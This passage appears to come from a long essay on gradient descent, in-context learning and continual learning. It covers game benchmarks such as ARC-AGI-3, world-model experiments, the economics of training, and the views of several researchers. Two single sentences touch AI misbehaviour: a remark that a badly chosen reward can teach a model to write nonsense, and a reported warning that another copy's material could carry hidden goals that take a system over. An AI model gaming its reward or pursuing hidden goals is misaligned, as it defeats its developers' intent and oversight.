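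People's later wins on a level were much quicker than their first. Some of the models repeated their winning route exactly, detours included. For example, a model that had gone to the door, then to the key and back to the door would do the same again, even after considering going straight to the key in its reasoning. Larger Qwen models did this less and the DeepSeek models hardly did it at all, so this repetition isn't an inherent weakness of in-context learning.

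The models' internal activity predicted people's brain activity, recorded in scans, about ten times as well as the other programs' did, with correlations of up to about 0.10 in visual areas. But the researchers reset the models' context at every moment of the game, and keeping only a tenth of the recent history made little difference. They conclude that the models resemble people in how they represent a game, not in how they learn or plan.

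### Competing with first-time players

ARC-AGI-3 measures more strictly how efficiently a system learns. It consists of 135 puzzle environments without instructions, made by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is

(human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person took 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count more toward the score. The model can think for any length of time between actions.

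When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, which ARC Prize later revised to 0.5%. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, up from 0.43% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

These scores are for the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. This harness carries forward the notes a model selects. According to ARC Prize, a second harness uses features designed by the model's developer, such as preserving the model's reasoning between moves and summarising long histories.

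| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" reasoning setting | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, "max" reasoning setting | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The weights are the same in each row, so the difference comes from what the model can carry from one move to the next. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With its reasoning kept, Sol solved all six levels. (A rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so the "tripled" in OpenAI's title must refer to a different starting score.)

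Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, so on this test an advanced model can learn in context at least as efficiently as people. It is harder to tell how new the puzzles were to the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

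The coin network would lead us to expect that pattern. But the pattern doesn't show what Anthropic trained the model on, and the Witness tests didn't include Astra.

Models have also done worse than people on more varied games. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 popular phone and computer games and had 106 people play ten of them for two minutes each. The best of seven models reached only 8.5% of the median person's score. The models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaved, even though they could keep notes on a scratchpad. But these models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, predate the recent gains on ARC-AGI-3, so the gap has probably narrowed.

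### Updating the weights during play

A network can also learn a new game by gradient descent while playing it. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with WARC, a small network of 35 million weights that predicts the next screen of an ARC-AGI-3 game. The researchers first trained it on recordings of other games. In a new game, it predicted the next screen, received the actual screen, and took 20 gradient steps before the next move. Each step replayed some older moves along with recent ones.

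Most of the screen stays the same from one move to the next, so copying the previous screen gets 98.8% of the squares right. The researchers therefore scored only the squares changed by each of 69 rules, such as "stepping on this tile rotates the key".

| Version | Average accuracy on changed squares |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, weights updated during play | 69.1% |
| No pretraining, weights updated during play | 35.0% |
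| Pretrained, with a running memory but frozen weights | 24.0% |
| Pretrained, frozen weights | 18.4% |

With updates, WARC learned about four in five of the rules to 80% accuracy, half of them within about 80 occurrences. It generalised to new situations. In one game, it correctly predicted the first move to the left after seeing a single move up. But it could also generalise too far, and often predicted that an object would pass through the first wall it met.

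Learning in the weights therefore doesn't have to take millions of examples, as long as pretraining has prepared the network. The comparison with frozen weights is less informative about in-context learning. The ordinary frozen version saw only the last three screens, so it had almost nothing to learn from. The version with a running memory had trained on just 16 or 17 games, and Onoda and colleagues note that in-context learning tends to emerge after training on many more.

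WARC also played poorly. Combined with a simple program that explored the game, it scored 0.46 on ARC-AGI-3's scale of 0 to 100, compared with 0.15 for the explorer alone. The low score was largely due to the explorer, which scored only 1.39 even when the researchers gave it perfect predictions. WARC stored what it learned in its weights, but the researchers discarded the updated network after each recording, so the study doesn't test whether that knowledge would last.

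### Do longer contexts or notes make up for forgetting?

A longer context postpones the loss, but models don't always use the extra space well. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has models play a long and fairly obscure board game ten times and scores only the last two attempts. When the context fills up, the software replaces older material with a summary. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points higher when the software waited until most of the context window was full than when it summarised at 250,000 tokens, but GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points lower with the longer context.

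The other way for models to carry lessons from one attempt to the next is to write notes. At first this hardly helped, and scores stayed roughly flat however often the models played. An outside audit in July 2026 found that the models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy.

Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's score after ten games with its score when it gets only two. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Models can therefore learn something useful from their own notes, and they are getting better at it. Some now do better than the median of 13 people who played under similar conditions, though the best person achieved all 21 objectives.

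More practice has not helped models much so far. When Epoch AI gave them 18 games instead of 10, their scores hardly changed, whereas people can need dozens of games to master Earthborne Rangers. Notes may record the main lessons of the first few games but miss the smaller improvements that come with long practice.

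## Is gradient descent enough to build capable systems?

Given enough data, computers and engineers, gradient descent can build systems that solve research-level mathematics problems. Nobody knows yet whether it can build one that learns an unfamiliar job the way a new employee does. What gradient descent can build doesn't depend much on whether brains follow gradients, because engineers can make things that evolution may have had no way to produce. *Brains and backprop* (2018), an essay about forecasting AI, points out that evolution might have given us wings or fins but not wheels, because a wheel has to be separate from its axle and no obvious evolutionary path leads to an animal in two parts.

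Engineers can also leave out features of the brain that a neuroscientist has to explain, such as sleep, brain chemistry and the brief all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, that neurons send. They need these features only if they do something useful that a machine can't do more simply. Instead of spiking, an artificial unit passes on a number such as 0.4. If a neuron has a 40% chance of firing in each of 100 short intervals, it fires about 40 times, give or take 5, so the fraction of intervals with a spike is roughly the same number. Geoffrey Hinton, one of Rumelhart's co-authors, argues that this randomness may even help by stopping a network from fitting accidental details. It gave him the idea for dropout, a training method that switches units off at random.

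### What gradient-trained systems could do by late 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI considered the test too easy to be useful. (Epoch AI had corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43 in the meantime, but that can't account for such a large difference.)

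METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 214 minutes for GPT-5, compared with about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which is more than two years older. By May 2026 it had reached at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

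These results rule out any simple argument that gradient descent can't produce systems that reason through hard problems. We can infer much less from them about how well the systems learn. Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the company SSI, explained why to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). He imagines two students who both become good at competitive programming, one after 10,000 hours of practice and the other after 100. They might do equally well in a contest, but the second will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more.

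METR's measure has the same limitation. It counts the hours a skilled person needs for the task, but not the years they spent becoming skilled or the data used to train the model.

Sutskever also suspects that tests influence training. Companies have teams that write new tasks for reinforcement learning, and those teams take inspiration from the tests because they want good scores on release day. This can make a model look more capable than it is, even if nobody cheats. He offers this as one reason a model could do well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first. Models have improved at programming since then, but his point about test scores still holds. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3, which count how many actions a model needs in an unfamiliar game, come closer to measuring how well a model learns.

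### What surrounds the gradient

Rumelhart and his co-authors had the essential rule in 1986, but nobody could have built a language model with it then. Modern training adds a lot to the rule, starting with the architecture, which is how the units connect. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes cites a 2020 comparison between transformers and LSTMs, an older design for processing text. The two designs' performance followed different curves as the networks grew, which shows that results depend on the network's design as well as the training rule.

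Engineers also modify the gradient step. The optimiser Adam keeps a running average of each weight's rate and another of the rate's square, then divides the first average by the square root of the second. In the two-weight network, the gradient was (−0.48, −0.30), so ordinary gradient descent moves w1 by 1.6 times as much as w2. Adam's first step moves both weights equally far, because dividing each rate by its own size leaves only its sign. Adam takes smaller steps where recent gradients have been inconsistent, because a rate that keeps changing sign averages out to nearly zero.

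Choosing the data takes more labour. Sutskever says pretraining made the choice easy, because the answer was to use everything. Reinforcement learning requires someone to decide which tasks to include and what to reward, and a poorly chosen reward can teach a model to write nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh". In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes job listings for people who convert old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings. The industry that supplies such examples earns billions of dollars a year.

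Finally, engineers run the whole process many times, changing designs that don't work. Each training run follows a gradient, but engineers find a good run largely by trial and error. Patel mentions public estimates that OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments, separate from the cost of serving users.

"Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," Richard Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025). He argues that it finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but if several solutions exist, nothing in the algorithm makes it choose a good one. He concludes that the people who build networks deserve the credit for how well the networks generalise.

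The two side-by-side weights from the example of forgetting show what he means. Any two weights that add up to 1 solve task A, whose input was (1, 1). But for a new input, (1, 0), the weights (1, 0) give 1, (0.5, 0.5) give 0.5, and (0, 1) give 0. Task A's loss is the same for all three pairs, so we can't use it to determine which answer is right.

Sutton goes a little too far, though, because gradient descent is biased toward certain solutions. In both of these cases, it finds the solution nearest its starting point. From (0, 0) it reached (0.5, 0.5), and from (0.8, 0) it would reach (0.9, 0.1). Whether that solution is good depends on the task, the starting weights and the architecture, all of which engineers choose.

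This makes it hard to say how much of the success is due to the rule. A commenter on *Brains and backprop* guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software tools and data of 2017, could nearly match the best results of 2017 within three years. If that is right, the main things missing in 1990 were computers and data, since students then already had backpropagation. But if we kept the computers and data and replaced backpropagation with random changes to a billion weights, pretraining would probably be hopeless. The rule and these resources multiply each other's effects, like the length and width of a rectangle, so we can't credit either with a separate share of the success.

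A good substitute for backpropagation may do nearly as well, as Kerjan and colleagues found on ImageNet. But their method still estimates the gradient, so the result doesn't suggest that engineers could do without gradients.

### The case for scale

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that simple, general methods that use a lot of computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on knowledge researchers built in. Many people who want to scale up language models cite the essay, but Sutton isn't sure it supports them. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models.

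According to Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the leading laboratories are betting on reinforcement learning. If a model learns to complete millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments, it should acquire general skills, such as working on an open-ended problem for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. Researchers once thought language processing contained many separate, fundamental problems, but larger models solved most of them. The optimists expect the same to happen with data inefficiency and the lack of continual learning.

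They also answer the objection that new employees often take six months to become useful, while a model's weights don't change on the job. Six months of experience might fit in the model's context. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, 26 working weeks of 40 hours come to about 2.1 million words, or 2.7 million tokens. Some models already accept a million tokens, so this isn't far-fetched, at least for the part of a job that consists of words.

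Even if the experience fits in the context, the model may not be able to use it. Patel quotes Dario Amodei as saying that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel asks why skills should carry over from office tasks to building a business if they don't carry over from short tasks to long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark and regards the whole bet as an open empirical question.

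### Paying for training once

The laboratories' bet could succeed even if models learn inefficiently, because a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over billions of uses. Patel compares such a model to a person who has to read every public code repository before she can program. Nobody would pay to train her, since she would be old by the time she finished and could then work on only one project at a time. A model that learns just as inefficiently can be worth training because copies of it can work on millions of projects.

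We can put this as a formula. Let F be the cost of teaching a model a skill, n the number of times customers use it, c the cost of running the model each time, and w what a person would charge. Training pays if

F/n + c < w, or equivalently n > F/(w − c)

Suppose F is $10 million, c is $1 and w is $50. The developer needs about 204,000 uses to break even. With 10 million uses, each costs $2, including its share of the training. If F were a thousand times larger, at $10 billion, the system would still be profitable with a billion uses, each costing $11.

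But if customers need the skill only 1,000 times, each use costs about $10,000. A person who learns it in a week, at a cost of $2,000, earns that back after about 40 uses. So inefficient learning is affordable only for common tasks. Many jobs include rare tasks, often because those tasks depend on one company's customers and systems.

In other domains, supplying the attempts is impractical. Patel's example is computer use, such as shopping on a website. Success is easy to check, yet models have improved more slowly at this than at mathematics or programming. He thinks this is because a skill must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can practise it in identical simulations that engineers can reset. A thousand copies can each try to add the same feature to their own copy of a program, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand copies trying to check out on its site.

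Engineers can build imitation websites, and Patel expects computer use to improve a lot once models can build them cheaply. He gives other reasons for the slow progress, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining, so computer use isn't a clean test of his idea. His argument is more persuasive for politics and business. The United States has held only 60 presidential elections, and nobody can rerun one with small changes to find out why the winner won.

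The laboratories can answer that a model won't need to practise elections if it has learned to plan and adapt elsewhere. In the formula, F for each new skill would then fall towards zero as the model's general skills improve. The economic case for inefficient training therefore already works for common tasks, but for other tasks it depends on how well models generalise.

### An engine with parts missing

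Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the 2016 paper proposing that the brain reduces many losses, thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected what to train for. His Asterisk essay, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, builds on a theory by Byrnes that divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. In this theory, the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing little and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth and supplies the rewards and other training signals.

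The theory tries to explain how evolution could give people feelings about things their ancestors never encountered. People feel ashamed of a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but no gene can specify "admired scientist". Marblestone explained the proposed answer to Patel in *Adam Marblestone* with a simpler case. The steering subsystem can make a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards her. Part of the learning subsystem then learns to predict the flinch. It can use anything she has learned, including the word "spider", so hearing that a spider is on her back can soon trigger the same reaction.

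Gradient descent could train such a predictor easily, since every flinch, or absence of one, provides a target. On this view, engineers have the right learning algorithm but use it to teach systems the wrong things. Marblestone suspects that the brain may even use "crappy versions of backprop" and get its advantage from its training signals and its ability to predict any part of what it senses from any other part.

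Some evidence fits the theory. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types in regions of the steering subsystem, as we would expect if evolution had put detailed instructions there. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hunger, which could require many cell types anyway. Songbirds are a more specific example. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then respond to how closely its own notes match. When it sings to a potential mate, these error signals are suppressed, so it performs without revising the song. The bird's brain apparently computes a reward from something it has learned, and can switch that reward off.

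Sutskever also thinks something is missing, but he suspects it is a principle of learning rather than better training signals. He told Patel that evolution might explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, because their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years. But it can't easily explain why people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, since both are recent. He takes this as a sign that people "might just have better machine learning, period". Marblestone could reply that evolved signals such as curiosity and the wish to impress others help with new subjects too. Their disagreement matters to engineers because better training signals would leave the learning method unchanged, while Sutskever's principle might replace part of it.

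One part Sutskever would add is a better *value function*, the running estimate of future reward that temporal-difference learning produces. A learner driver has something like this, because she can tell immediately that she is driving badly. Emotions may be part of the human value function. Sutskever mentions a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. But Sutskever thinks a value function only speeds up learning, and that the deeper problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

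Ilya Sutskever doesn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them, because companies now keep such ideas to themselves. Nobody outside can judge a principle he won't describe. He also has an interest in such a principle existing, because his company, SSI, has raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach.

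### The wrong kind of learner

Sutton thinks that language models learn what a person would say, when an intelligent system needs to learn what will happen if it acts. In his view, a model that predicts the next token has no real goal, because its predictions don't change the world. Without a goal there is no right thing to say, so nothing in ordinary use could show that the model was wrong. He would begin with a system that acts, observes the results and keeps learning for its whole life. Such a system would predict the consequences of its actions as well as its rewards, so it would learn from everything it senses.

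Patel objected that models trained by reinforcement learning do have goals, such as solving Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions by computation, whereas it has to learn about the physical world from experience. They also disagreed about imitation. Patel said that hunting seals in the Arctic involves so many steps that nobody could work it out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but said that imitation is a small addition to trial and error and prediction. He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

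Even if Sutton is right about the goal, language models could be a useful place to start. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that fossil fuels weren't a dead end for civilisation just because they aren't renewable. Human text might similarly get models to the point where they can learn from experience. Sutton accepts that it's possible to start with human knowledge, but says that historically researchers get attached to it and lose to people who don't. AlphaZero, for instance, learned Go without human games and surpassed AlphaGo, which had used them. But Go has exact rules and a program can play itself millions of times, which isn't possible with most jobs, so the example supports Sutton's view less than it seems to.

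Sutton objects mainly to what language models learn and when they learn it. His objection doesn't rule out gradient descent, which is still part of continual backpropagation, a method he helped develop.

Byrnes expects a more thorough break, arguing in *Foom & Doom 1* that the human cortex is proof of a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. People invented farming, computers and rockets with the same basic brain design, without evolving further. They can also start and run a company without outside help, whereas language models still need people to step in. He thinks developers are making up for the wrong kind of algorithm with huge amounts of computing power and engineering labour, and that more of both will never close the gap.

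One objection is that somebody would have found a better algorithm by now. He replies that simple ideas can take a long time to arrive. Suitcases, for example, went without wheels for decades. This shows that a better algorithm could have escaped notice, but it isn't evidence that one exists. The cortex is better evidence, because it learns some things more efficiently than current systems can. But it proves only that some physical system can learn this efficiently. The cortex might use a form of gradient descent with better losses, as Marblestone's view would allow, and a language model might reach the same abilities by a different route.

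Byrnes also guesses that human-level AI will eventually need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training. By the same count as for a car's computer, the brain has about 1,500 synapses for every weight that a card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold. His guess can therefore be right only if most of the brain's synapses are unnecessary for intelligence or far easier to compress than they look. He says he isn't defending the guess in that essay.

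### Why a question about the brain became a question about forecasts

These positions imply very different futures. In 2018, *Brains and backprop* proposed that whether the brain uses backpropagation might decide between them. The brain still outperformed AI in many ways, and the essay asked whether this was because the brain had some "secret sauce" or because engineers needed better versions of what they already had.

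| What neuroscientists might find about backpropagation | What the essay infers about human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Brains can't do it | Unclear |
| Brains could do it, but evolution was unlikely to produce it | Unclear |
| Evolution could have produced it, but brains use something else | There is probably a better algorithm, so human-level AI is far off |
| Brains use it | Current methods are on the right track, so human-level AI is closer |

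The argument's premise is that evolution would have found the best learning rule available to it. But the best rule for slow, noisy neurons may not be the best one for a computer, so finding that brains use a different rule would not show that engineers should use it too. Finding that brains do use backpropagation would also settle less than the table suggests, because if Marblestone is right, their advantage could still come from training signals that no laboratory has copied.

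Commenters on the essay thought the more relevant question was whether brains use gradient descent at all, by any method. One added that backpropagation can train networks that represent objects in very different ways, so a breakthrough in representation might be necessary whatever the learning rule. When someone asked years later for an updated view, the essay's author admitted not having thought about it since. The performance of AI systems is now more informative about how far current methods can go than anything neuroscientists have found about the brain's learning rule.

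The gap in data between people and models is also a weak basis for forecasts, because it can support opposite conclusions. If it shows that an important algorithm is missing, a sceptic can conclude that human-level AI is far away because nobody knows what the algorithm is. Byrnes concludes that it could arrive suddenly, because once somebody finds the algorithm, developing it into something smarter than people might take no more than 30 person-years of work, or three years for a team of ten. He thinks human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but admits that nobody really knows.

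Both conclusions are consistent with the gap, because the gap doesn't indicate how long the discovery will take or how much work will remain afterwards. Someone who accepts the laboratories' economic argument can also conclude that the missing algorithm hardly matters for the many common tasks where inefficient training is already profitable.

The forecast also depends on what kind of system developers are trying to build. Sutskever thinks the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) encourages people to imagine a finished system that can do every job. He would rather aim for something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and can learn any job. Developers can tolerate data inefficiency if they want the finished system, but a system that learns inefficiently doesn't meet Sutskever's standard. A system that did might also advance faster than any person, because its copies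 could work in different jobs and combine what they learned. Sutton warns that this could endanger the system itself, since material from another copy could contain hidden goals that take it over.

### A driving test for learning algorithms

A challenge from Byrnes would test these positions concretely. A general learning program with no parts designed for driving would be given a youth's worth of experience and then about 30 hours of driving. It would receive only minimal instruction.

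Eighteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours, so driving makes up only 0.03% of that time. The program could use any amount of computing power and rehearse any number of times between lessons, but it should then have to meet the same standard as a newly qualified driver.

A program that passed the test could well have learned by gradient descent, so the test can't show how brains learn. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because the program might lack a good architecture, the right training signals, a better learning rule or something that people inherit. Sutskever recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life at home and seen little variety. He suspects evolution explains much of this. By his reasoning, programming would be a better test than driving, because inherited skills should help people less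 with it. But the program would have to start without the huge amount of human code that current models learn from.
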